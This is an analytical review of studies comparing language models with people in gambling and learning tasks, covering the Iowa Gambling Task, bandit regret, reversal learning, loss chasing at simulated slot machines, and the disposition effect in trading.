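In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from four decks of cards and has to learn the odds as well. Decks A and B pay large rewards, but their penalties add up to more than the rewards. Decks C and D pay smaller rewards but yield a net gain. Penalties are less frequent in B than in A, and in D than in C. A player who attends mainly to the rewards will keep drawing from A and B and lose money.

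Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave the same instructions to 120 people in Xi'an and to five models, each of which played 120 runs of 80 rounds. The researchers replaced the card decks with treasure chests and changed the payoffs because the models had probably read about the original task. Players began with a loan of 2,000 points and a hint that some chests were worse than others. The models wrote a reason before each choice.

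All five models scored higher than the people on the usual measure, which is the share of draws from good decks minus the share from bad ones. Their average lead over people ranged from 1.1 standard deviations for GPT-4o to 2.5 for DeepSeek-R1. In the last ten rounds, people drew from the good decks 62% of the time, GPT-4o 71%, and the other four models 96% or 97%.

| Player | Deck C, last ten rounds | Deck D, last ten rounds | Retention (A) | Curvature (α) | λ |
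|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 29% | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 44% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 88% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 57% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 80% | 15% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 39% | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

The last three columns come from a learning formula that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices. Each deck has a running value. In every round the formula multiplies that value by A and, for the deck just drawn, adds the prospect-theory value of the result, with the same exponent α for gains and losses. The player then favours decks with higher running values. A sets how much past results still count, although Li and colleagues call it a learning rate. At the human average of 0.71, a result keeps about 3% of its original weight after ten rounds, compared with about 80% at DeepSeek-R1's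 0.98.

The models and the people received identical instructions, but every prompt also listed all of the model's earlier choices, rewards and penalties. After each round, people saw only that round's score and their running total, and had to remember the rest. This difference probably explains much of the models' lead, because the rare, heavy penalties that make a deck bad are easy to forget.

Li and colleagues conclude that every model except GPT-4o was more loss averse than people. This is convincing for o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For Claude and Gemini, it depends on the statistical test, since their λs are within 0.1 of the human average. The human estimates are heavily skewed (median 0.59, average 1.10), so a test that compares ranks shows a difference even though the averages are close. Because the median is below 1, more than half of the people were gain seeking.

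The curvature α matters more here than λ. With the average human parameters, a loss ten times as large as a typical gain weighs about 2.3 times as much as the gain (1.10 × 10^0.32). It weighs 6.4 times as much for GPT-4o and 13 times as much for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o reacts far more strongly to a big penalty than the average person does, despite its lower λ, because its α is close to 1 and it hardly discounts large amounts. Its λ alone would suggest that it is drawn to the bad decks.

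People split their good draws almost evenly between C, with its frequent small penalties, and D, with its rarer and larger ones. Each model favored one of the two, which Li and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to how often penalties occur, but the models didn't all favor the same one. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred D, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred C. The two that preferred C also have the highest λ values, which would make sense if they judged each round by its net result. The reward in a round can cancel a small penalty in C, but a large penalty in D leaves a net loss.

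In a further check on GPT-4o alone, Li and colleagues added 100 or 200 points to every round's score and, in other variants, halved or doubled the scores, with ten runs of each variant. GPT-4o still preferred D in all of them. If that preference had depended on scores falling below zero, adding a constant should have weakened it, as in the $100 test for loss aversion. Ten runs can't rule out a small change, but the result doesn't support the idea that GPT-4o chose D to avoid losses.

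### Bandits and regret

A bandit task has the same structure without the penalties built into the cards. It takes its name from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit", and its options are called arms. The player has to divide its choices between exploitation, or taking the arm that looks best so far, and exploration, or trying another arm to learn about it. Regret measures the cost of getting this wrong. If the best arm pays 60 points on average and the player chooses one that pays 45, the regret for that round is 15. Over T rounds the total is

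Regret = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), for t = 1 to T

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(aₜ) that of the arm chosen in round t. A player that never explores may run up regret forever on a mediocre arm, and one that never stops exploring pays for it in every round.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared models with people in two such games. The easier game had two arms and ten rounds. Each arm had a fixed average, drawn at random from a range centred on zero, so about half the arms lost money. The harder game had four arms and 300 rounds. The arms' averages started at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drifted with a pull towards 50, so players had to keep checking arms they had abandoned. The human data came from earlier experiments, with 45 people in the first game and 31 in the second.

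For the harder game, Zhang and colleagues calculated regret from the points actually awarded in each round, so even an agent that perfectly predicted each arm's average reward would have some regret. The table also includes the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), a standard method that adds a bonus to arms it has tried less. An agent could run UCB as an external tool.

| Player | Regret, two fixed arms, 10 rounds | Regret, four drifting arms, 300 rounds |
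|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to think aloud | 12.7 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked to think aloud | 15.7 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked to think aloud | 16.6 | 1,678 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 11.9 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 14.1 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 19.7 | 2,551 |
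| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 15.7 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0 | 1,532 |
| UCB | 14.7 | 2,308 |

In the easy game the differences are small, roughly the regret from one bad choice. In the hard game the models that answered immediately averaged 8 to 12 points of regret per round, compared with 5 for people. Written reasoning closed most of that gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 5 points less total regret than people when it reasoned in writing, and DeepSeek-R1 had only 23 points more, although Zhang and colleagues say that people consistently had the lowest regret. Each model played the hard game 15 times, with standard errors of about 170 points or more, so the best models and people are effectively tied.

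Reasoning raised regret in the easy game for three of the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it, probably because exploration lowers early rewards and ten rounds leave little time to make up the loss. When they extended the two-armed game to 300 rounds, models with more advanced reasoning came close to the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues measured how players explored by fitting a formula in which an arm's attraction is its estimated payoff, plus φ times the player's uncertainty about it, plus a bonus if it was the last arm chosen. A positive φ means that the player seeks out arms it knows little about, which is called directed exploration. In random exploration, the player sometimes picks a worse-looking arm for no evident reason. In the easy game, φ was 1.08 for people, slightly below zero for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, 2.56 for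 o3-mini on high reasoning, and 3.61 for DeepSeek-R1. In the hard game, φ was 0.88 for people and negative for every model, ranging from −2.5 to −10.5.

The negative φ values in the hard game, where payoffs drift, may show only that models fail to go back and check arms they left earlier, not that they dislike uncertainty. UCB has a built-in uncertainty bonus, yet its fitted φ was 1.40 in the easy game and −9.98 in the hard one. It assumes that payoffs are fixed, so it doesn't treat an arm it left 100 rounds ago as newly uncertain. The negative values can hardly reflect loss aversion either, because payoffs in the hard game are almost always positive.

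### Repeating wins and sitting out losses

Two simpler measures describe how a player reacts to results. Win-stay is how often the player repeats a choice after a win, and lose-shift is how often it switches after a loss. Both are now common measures for language models, but they are easy to misread.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose repeatedly between two arms, each of which paid either 100 gold coins or nothing. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds per condition and could answer only with a single letter. When both arms had a 25% chance of paying and the settings allowed little randomness, the models switched arms after only 3% to 9% of the rounds that paid nothing. In at least 90% of the games, one arm received 80% or more of the choices. People in an earlier experiment divided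 their choices about evenly between the arms.

A low lose-shift rate is a fault only if a loss is a reason to switch arms. When the arms were equally good, rarely switching did not reduce the models' rewards, and they earned about 25 per game. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, rarely switching was close to ideal. GPT-4.1 averaged 73.2 rewards and Gemini 74.2, while always choosing the better arm would earn 75.

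*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in a game in which the better option changes. On each of 250 trials, the model chose between two planets by answering with one letter, and won or lost 100 coins. In one phase, choosing the first planet won 80% of the time and choosing the second won 20%. Another phase reversed these odds, and in a third both planets won half the time. The prompt warned that the better planet might change several times. A phase ended once seven of the last ten choices were for the target planet, or after 16 trials. Each model played 200 games with the phases in a fixed cycle and 200 with them in a random order.

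All three models repeated a choice after more than 93% of their wins. Their reactions to losses were much weaker.

| Player | Order of phases | Switched after a loss | Regret in the 20 trials after a change, in coins | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Random | 21.0% | 317 | 136 |
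| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 369 | 131 |
| People, earlier data | | 49.5% | 354 | 137 |

Choosing at random, which the table does not include, would win 125 of the 250 trials on average, because the two planets' chances of winning add up to 100% in every phase. With the fixed cycle, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than this and DeepSeek-V3.2 did far worse. Players who are slow to switch lose more often, because the odds change soon after they settle on the right planet.

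Suppose a player is sure that its planet is currently the 80% one, that the odds have a one in ten chance of reversing before each trial, and that there is no even phase. After one loss, the chance that the odds have reversed is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%, so the player should stay. A second loss in a row raises the chance to about 68%, so the player should switch. If each loss independently triggers a switch at the rates in the table, people leave after two losses on average, which is close to this rule. Gemini and GPT-5.2 leave after four or five, and DeepSeek-V3.2 after more than 25.

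The models were not all rigid for the same reason. Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that updates the value Q of the chosen planet after each result r, coded as +1 or −1:

new Q = old Q + η × (r − old Q)

The learning rate η can differ between wins and losses. Suppose a planet that wins 80% of the time has a value of 0.6, its true average, and then loses once. With the loss learning rates fitted to the fixed cycle, its value drops to 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3.2 (η = 0.026), 0.41 for GPT-5.2 (0.117) and 0.18 for Gemini 3 Flash (0.260). The human rate of 0.755 lowers it to −0.61. DeepSeek's learning rate for wins was much higher, at 0.42. Gemini's rates for wins and losses were about equal, but it almost always chose whichever planet had the higher value, even when the difference was small.

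That conclusion depends on the formula. In a second version, a loss on one planet also counts as partial evidence for the other. Gemini's learning rates are then 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses, so it too appears to neglect losses. DeepSeek neglects losses in both versions, which makes that finding more secure. Wang and colleagues treat the parameters as descriptions of behaviour within a chosen formula, not as psychological constants.

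Wang and colleagues' claim that unpredictability makes models more rigid is less well supported. They measured perseveration, the number of consecutive trials on which a model kept choosing the planet that had been better before. It rose from 20 to 27 trials for DeepSeek when the order of phases became random, and from 7 to 10 or 11 for the other two models. But in the random order, a phase in which neither planet is better can be followed by the same odds that preceded it. This happens for a quarter of the phases that have a better planet, and the published definition of perseveration doesn't exclude them. A model that rightly stays with its planet would then count as perseverating. These repeated odds could also help explain why regret fell and wins rose in the random order, a result they present as a paradox.

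*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes a similar test, including a reversal task, of Centaur, a language model trained on data from human psychology experiments. After a single reversal at trial 50, Centaur shifted only weakly away from the previously better option on average, and in some runs it did not react at all. Training on human choices evidently did not teach it to react as people do.

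Some language models switch too readily after losses, rather than too rarely. *Reflection-Bench* (2024) includes an example in which GPT-4o always stayed with its choice after a win and switched after a loss, and so missed the larger pattern in the payoffs.

Models can also react strongly to negative feedback when it is unambiguous. Li and colleagues gave the same five models a card-sorting game in which the correct rule changed without warning but the feedback was always accurate. On a scale where 1 is a complete change of mind, the fitted response to negative feedback was between 0.95 and 1.00 for the models and 0.92 for people. Four of the five models scored higher than people overall, but at least half of each of those four models' errors came from sticking to the old rule, compared with less than half for people. When feedback is noisy, a player has to judge whether a loss is bad luck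 or a sign of change, and the models in the reversal game seem to have misjudged this.

### One history, four different choices

Weak learning from losses, too little exploration and loss aversion can all produce poor results in a repeated game, but they lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has played 12 rounds with four options, has 100 rounds left, and has seen these results.

| Option | Results so far | Average | Average if losses count as zero | Average if losses count double |
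|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100, −100, +100, −100 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| B | +60, −30, +60, −30 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| C | +10, +10, +10, +10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | Never tried | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An agent that learns nothing from losses remembers only A's two big wins and chooses A. A loss-averse agent with a λ of 2, or any λ above 1.33, prefers C, which has never produced a loss. An agent that weighs everything correctly but doesn't explore chooses B, which has the best average so far. A good explorer tries D, because there is plenty of time to profit if D turns out to be better. In the final round there is no time left to profit from that discovery, so B becomes the sensible choice. Changing the number of remaining rounds therefore shows whether an agent that picks B is neglecting to explore.

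An agent may choose A because it failed to learn from its losses, or because it remembers them but gives them less than 57% as much weight as gains. The experimenter can tell which by stating the payoffs outright, as in the gambles of the previous section. An agent that only failed to learn will then turn A down, while one that underweights losses will still choose it.

By this standard, the bandit results provide very little evidence about loss aversion. In the reversal game, every win and every loss was 100 coins, so the planet that wins more often is better at any λ. Loss aversion, if it had any effect, would probably make an agent abandon a planet sooner after a loss, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did the opposite. In the earlier bandit with gold coins, agents could fail to win coins but could not lose them. Among these learning tasks, only the Iowa decks offered a clear trade-off between higher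 rewards and heavier losses, and the models mostly avoided the heavy-loss decks because they paid less overall.

The same behaviour can receive opposite labels. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) counts simulated stock traders as loss averse if they keep their trading style after recent losses, particularly when they have fallen below break-even, on the grounds that a loss-averse trader resists changing course while behind. By that measure, GPT-4o mini, Gemini and Qwen showed clear loss aversion, and DeepSeek showed less. DeepSeek-V3.2 also stuck with its choices after losses in the reversal game, but there the fitted learning rates suggest that it had hardly taken the losses into account. A trader would get the same score whether it stayed because it was unwilling to abandon a losing position or because it had learned nothing from the loss. Distinguishing the two requires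 a second measurement, such as asking the trader what it now expects the position to earn.

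## Raising the stake after a loss in gambling tasks

Loss chasing means staking a larger share of one's remaining money after a loss. This is more drastic than what a trader does by holding on to a losing position, which leaves the same asset at risk. Clinicians count loss chasing among the signs of pathological gambling. Loss chasing and loss aversion both start from a dislike of losing, but in prospect theory a high λ on its own is a reason not to gamble at all, and chasing comes from other parts of the theory.

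### Why a loss might lead to a bigger bet

Take a slot machine that pays three times the stake with a 30% chance and otherwise keeps it. A $10 bet gains $20 or loses $10, and loses $1 on average. A gambler with $100 and the parameters of Tversky and Kahneman's median subject, including a λ of 2.25, scores it as

0.318 × 20^0.88 − 2.25 × 0.588 × 10^0.88 = 4.4 − 10.0 = −5.6

where 0.318 and 0.588 are the decision weights for chances of 30% and 70%. She refuses.

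Now suppose she is already $20 down and still measures everything from $100. If she stops, she keeps a loss of $20, which is worth −2.25 × 20^0.88 = −31.4. If she bets another $10, she either gets back to $100, which is worth zero, or, with a 70% chance, falls to $70. The bet is worth −2.25 × 0.588 × 30^0.88 = −26.4, which is higher than −31.4, so she bets. As in any choice among losses alone, λ multiplies both values and doesn't affect the choice. She bets because of the curvature of the value function and the decision weights, which reduce the 70% chance of losing to 59%. If she accepted the $20 loss and measured from $80 instead, the first calculation would apply again and she would decline the bet.

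Wanting to break even can also raise stakes. To recover everything with one win, she has to bet half of what she has lost. That is $10 when she is $20 down, $15 if that bet fails, and $22.50 if the next one fails too, which is 41% of her remaining $55. After another loss, she no longer has enough money to break even with one bet. Under the formula, she takes every bet in this series, because each one is a scaled-up copy of the first.

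In experiments with real money, Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, found both this break-even effect and a house-money effect, which is a greater willingness to take risks after a gain. The usual explanation for the house-money effect, which *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* repeats, is that people who are ahead count a loss as a smaller gain until they have used up their winnings. Until then, λ does not apply. After a loss, most people in Thaler and Johnson's experiments took less risk, unless the bet offered a chance to win the money back.

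Evidence from real gamblers is similar. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, a study of individual horse-race bets, reports that people made riskier bets after gains and safer ones after losses. They also preferred to break even, but this did not necessarily lead them to choose riskier bets. People therefore do not normally chase every loss, and a model that did would not simply be copying them.

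### Six models at a slot machine

The most detailed test on language models uses the slot machine described above. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 and let them play until they stopped or went broke. Every bet was $10 in one condition, and in the other the model chose a stake of $5 to $100 each round. Each model played 1,600 games per condition, across 32 versions of the prompt. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, not to suggest that a model feels a craving.

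The models are small or date from 2024 and 2025. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 have 8 and 9 billion parameters, and the other four are the cheaper models in their families.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average chosen bet | Average loss per game, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | $7.41 |
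| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | $27.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | $51.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | $59.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | $16.99 |

All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose the size of their bets than when the bet was fixed. Part of the difference comes from the design, because a player who can bet everything can lose $100 in one round, while a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten. The models with fixed bets stopped after two to nine rounds on average. When the models chose their bets, they staked at least half of their balance in about one round in five.

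Bankruptcy doesn't always involve chasing losses, either. Of Gemini's 769 bankrupt games with chosen bets, 320 ended on the first bet, when there was no earlier loss to chase. Claude and Llama played longer, averaging about 28 rounds per game.

Only some prompts gave the model enough information to work out that the game was a losing one. The basic version gave neither the odds nor the payout. Lee and colleagues added up to five things to it: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the threefold payout, and the 30% chance of winning. A model needs both the payout and the odds to work out that it loses 10 cents per dollar on average, and only a quarter of the prompts included both. With those prompts, four of the models still went bankrupt in 7.5% (Gemma) to 79% (Llama) of the games in which they chose their bets. Across these four models,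 the bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of the five additions to 59% with all of them. Among prompts with the same number of additions, the rate was 5 to 8 percentage points lower for those that included both the odds and the payout.

### What the loss-chasing index measures

To measure chasing itself, Lee and colleagues calculate the share of the balance at stake in each round, r = bet / balance, and compare it before and after every loss:

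Loss-chasing index = average of max(0, (r_next − r) / r) over all losses followed by another decision to bet

A model that stakes 10% of its balance, loses, and then stakes 15% scores 0.5 for that loss. If it instead stakes less than 10% after the loss, it scores zero. After a single loss, the share of the balance staked rose by an average of 58% when the models chose how much to bet and 10% when every bet was $10.

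The 10% shows a problem with the index, because models with fixed bets could not raise their stakes. Suppose a player has $100 and always bets $10. The first bet is 10% of the balance. After a loss, the next bet is 11.1% of the remaining $90, which the index counts as a rise of 11%. If the player is down to $20 and loses again, the same $10 goes from half of the balance to all of it, a rise of 100%. In general, when a player loses a constant bet b from a balance B, the index counts the next bet as a rise of b / (B − b).

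Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret the index as a measure of how exposed the model is after a loss, not of deliberate escalation. They also check it against the changes after runs of one to five losses. At every run length, the rise was larger when the model chose its bets than when the bets were fixed.

But fixed $10 bets are too low a baseline, because the automatic rise grows with the size of the bet. A player who starts with $100 and bets $20 every time scores 25% after losing the first round. One who bets $37 every time scores about 58%, the same as the models' average. The models' average chosen bets ranged from $11 to $45, so much of their 58% could come from the shrinking balance rather than from raised stakes. Counting every fall as zero inflates the index further. A player who randomly doubles or halves the share of the balance they bet after each loss averages 50%,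 even though increases and decreases are equally likely.

A bet's share of the balance can rise after a loss even if the bet stays constant, because the balance has shrunk. After a win, the share can rise only if the model bets more dollars. The average rise in share after a single win was 28%, so the models evidently raised their stakes at times. But they did so after wins as well, which fits the house-money effect better than chasing. A cleaner test of chasing would compare the change in dollars staked after wins and losses of the same size, and would count decreases as well as increases.

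A sensible gambler provides another comparison. The Kelly criterion, which Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) explain in *KellyBench*, gives the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth:

f = (r × p − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. The formula doesn't depend on past results, so after a loss a Kelly bettor stakes the same share of a smaller balance, which is fewer dollars. Her score on the loss-chasing index is zero. For the slot machine, with r = 2 and p = 0.3, f is −0.05, and a negative share means she shouldn't bet at all.

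### What happens when the model can change its bet

A model that can choose its bet can also bet more than $10, so either the choice or the larger bets could cause the bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by setting caps of $10, $30, $50 and $70. In one condition the model always bet the cap, and in the other it could bet any amount up to the cap. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash played 50 games in each condition, with all five additions in the prompt. On average, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher when the model chose the amount, with the largest gap at $70.

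The models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets than when bets were fixed, even though they bet less per round. At the $70 cap, GPT-4o mini chose bets of $21 on average and lost everything in 40% of games. When each bet had to be $70, it played in only 36% of games, never bet again after a first loss, and never went bankrupt. The comparison is fairer for Gemini, which played every game in both conditions. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with fixed bets and 62% with bets it chose, but when it chose, it also played twice as many rounds and staked $282 per game instead of $188. When Lee and colleagues counted only the bankruptcies that occurred before a player had staked $100 in total, the gaps between the two conditions shrank to between 4 and 14 percentage points. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either condition at any cap.

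A second experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B alone, added one freedom at a time.

| Who sets the bet | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program, $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

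Llama's bankruptcy rate rose from 5% to 85% when it could choose its bet every round. Choosing only once made almost no difference, and neither did raising the cap from $70 to $100. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting causes bankruptcy because it lets the model choose its stake after a loss, which is when chasing happens.

The table supports part of this. The freedom to revise the bet clearly mattered, and large bets alone don't explain the result, because Llama's average bet was smallest in the condition with the most bankruptcies. But the largest increase was in how long Llama played. Anyone who keeps playing a game with negative expected value will eventually go broke, whether the stakes rise, fall or stay the same. Llama may have raised its bets after losses, or it may have lowered them and kept playing because another small bet seemed affordable. A player with a fixed $70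 bet can't do the latter, because one loss leaves only $30 and the next bet takes all of it. An experiment that let the model lower its bet after a loss but not raise it could tell these explanations apart.

The average gap in bankruptcy rates between fixed bets and bets the models chose was 22 percentage points. Telling the models that the game had a negative expected value, and that stopping immediately would maximise their expected value, reduced the gap to 8 points.

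### Targets that move

Lee and colleagues also found that the models took more risk when asked to set their own goal. They tested this in an investment game. In each round, the model could take its money and leave, or choose one of three gambles, which paid 1.8 times the stake with a 50% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance, or 9 times with a 10% chance. All three lose 10 cents per dollar on average, so the choice between them shows whether the model prefers long shots without affecting its average return.

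The six models went bankrupt in about 19% of games without a goal and in about 36% when the prompt asked them to set a target. The increase was 33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 4 for Llama and almost zero for Gemma, the reverse of what one would expect from Llama's slot machine results. An instruction to maximise reward did not raise bankruptcies in this way. With a target, the share of choices that went to the 10% long shot also rose, from 26–32% to 38–42%. The exact shares for the two GPT models are unreliable because many of their answers broke off before the final decision, but their complete answers also show a rise.

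Prospect theory offers a simple explanation. A model that starts with $100 and aims for $200 may come to treat $200 as its reference point. It then starts $100 below that point, where the theory predicts risk seeking. Because this doesn't require an earlier loss, it isn't loss chasing in the strict sense, although the psychology would be the same.

Long shots may be a reasonable way to pursue such a target. To turn $10 into at least $90, a player can take the 10% gamble once. With the 50% gamble, she would have to stake everything and win four times in a row, a chance of only 6.25%. The bigger mistake is to set an ambitious target in a game that loses money and then to raise it, because a player who raises her target whenever she gets close never reaches the point where she would stop. Counting only targets they stated outright, the models raised their target in 25% to 37% of games with a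 goal prompt and almost never without one.

Some of the written answers explicitly state a wish to break even. GPT-4o mini, down to $70 in the investment game, wrote of "the need to recover from the previous loss" and set a target of $100. Lee and colleagues also searched the slot-machine answers for words such as "recover" and "win back". In five of the six models, these words were more common when the model chose its bets than when the bets were fixed. But the search also counts warnings, as in one of their examples, where GPT-4.1 mini mentions the temptation to bet more to recover losses and then adds that this could use up its money. Their examples of the house-money effect are even weaker, since two of the three come from games in which the model was not ahead, with balances of $80 and $100.

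### Betting signals inside the models

Lee and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama and Gemma, whose internal workings are open to inspection. Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. After removing whatever the current balance and round number could explain, they used the activations just before each decision to try to predict the share of the balance at stake, the loss-chasing index, and whether the bet was at least half of the balance.

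In the slot machine game, the models' activations predicted all three measures, but only weakly. They explained 17% of the remaining variation in the share at stake for Gemma and 11% for Llama. For the loss-chasing index, they explained 6% for Gemma and 11% for Llama, and for very large bets, 5% and 4%. A formula that worked for one game failed in another.

They then took the difference between the models' average activations before unusually high bets and before unusually low ones, and added this "high bet" direction to the activations as the models played. Both Gemma and Llama staked a larger share of their balance. Removing the direction lowered the average share from 6.6% to 2.8% for Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% for Llama. Random directions of the same size had less effect than adding the "high bet" direction at full strength. The direction therefore influences how much these models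 bet in general. The only link to chasing losses is that, in Gemma, adding the direction had a slightly stronger effect after losses than after wins.

### Rich, middle-income and poor gamblers

GPT-4.1, a larger version of one of these models, behaved differently at another slot machine. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave it one of three persona prompts, each with its own starting balance and goal. A winning bet returned twice the stake, and the model didn't know the odds. It played 150 sessions with each persona, with up to 50 rounds per session.

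| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 | $9.64 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 | $22.48 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its finances | 37.4 | $6.74 |

At least half of the poor persona's sessions lasted the full 50 rounds. The poor persona also had the largest average bet relative to its starting balance, at 13.5% compared with 4.5% for the middle-income persona. Dubedy interprets this as risk-seeking in the domain of losses, as prospect theory predicts, even though the persona was not instructed to follow the theory.

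A simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 followed its prompts, which told the poor persona to take risks and the rich one to avoid them. The poor persona also started with no losses, so its $50 put it "in losses" only relative to some higher sum that the prompt never mentioned. Dubedy acknowledges that the balances differ by a factor of 200, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of wealth from the rest of the persona. Giving all three personas the same balance and the same goal would be a much better test.

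The reactions to wins and losses are more informative, and bets did not rise after losses. The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and about $25 after losses. Dubedy attributes this to a belief in winning streaks, but it also fits the house-money effect. The poor persona bet about the same after wins and losses. It would still look like a chaser on the loss-chasing index, because a constant bet of $6.74 from a $50 balance becomes a 16% larger share of the balance after the first loss.

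On one of Dubedy's three machines, betting more after losses would have been the right strategy. Its chance of paying out started at 40% and rose by 5 percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%. If a win resets the chance to 40%, a player who always bets the same amount loses about 10 cents per dollar. But after three losses in a row, the chance is 55% and each dollar staked gains 10 cents on average. GPT-4.1 could have discovered this only by tracking its results. It rated the machine about as fair as one that paid out 35% of the time.

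### Newer models in poker and football betting

Tests of 2026 models come from more complicated games and measure chasing only indirectly. In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, play 1,000 hands of poker against one another. Their "composure" score measures how much a model changes how often and how aggressively it plays in the seven hands after a "bad beat", a loss with a hand that had been likely to win. A score of 1 means no change. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.89, and the other six were within 0.024 of it. The models apparently changed their play only a little after an unlucky loss, though the score doesn't show whether they became bolder or more careful.

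In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave one player at a poker table 500 or 100 chips while the others had 1,000. Most of the six models entered fewer hands when they had fewer chips. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less when it had only 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. The models generally became more cautious instead of taking more risk to catch up, but they had no losses to win back, because the experimenters assigned the smaller stacks and each prompt described only the current hand.

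The football-betting test in *KellyBench* comes closer, because the agents lost money they had held in the game. Grady and colleagues had five models bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with five runs each. The agents could build forecasting models and had to place at least one bet, however small, on every match day. All five models lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs ended in ruin. Grady and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to forecasts that were worse than the bookmakers' odds, and say that poor control of stakes often made the losses worse. One Kimi K2.5 run ended after the model accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a single match. The model had written a correct Kelly formula for sizing bets but never used it to place one.

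The two strongest models sometimes lowered their stakes after losses. After a series of losses, one run of Claude Opus 4.6 cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of what the Kelly formula recommended. One run of GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and bet pennies for the rest of the season. Grady and colleagues don't report how stakes changed after losses across all 25 runs, so it is unclear how typical these two runs were.

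## How the disposition effect is measured and what can cause it

In 1985, Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winners more readily than losers. *What Drives the Disposition Effect?* (Barberis and Xiong, 2009) lists later studies that found it among private investors in the United States, Finland and China, among home sellers and, in a weaker form, among American fund managers. Bachmann (2024) considers the effect's existence settled but its cause still debated. The debate matters for language model agents because several different causes produce the same selling pattern, and most don't involve loss aversion.

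### Counting gains and losses

Terrance Odean introduced the standard measure in 1998, using the records of 10,000 households that traded through an American discount broker between 1987 and 1993. For each day on which an investor sold something, he sorted every share in her portfolio into one of four groups. A share that she sold was a realised gain if its price stood above her average purchase price, and otherwise a realised loss. A share that she kept was a paper gain or a paper loss by the same rule. He then added up the groups across all investors and days and calculated two proportions:

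PGR = realised gains / (realised gains + paper gains)

PLR = realised losses / (realised losses + paper losses)

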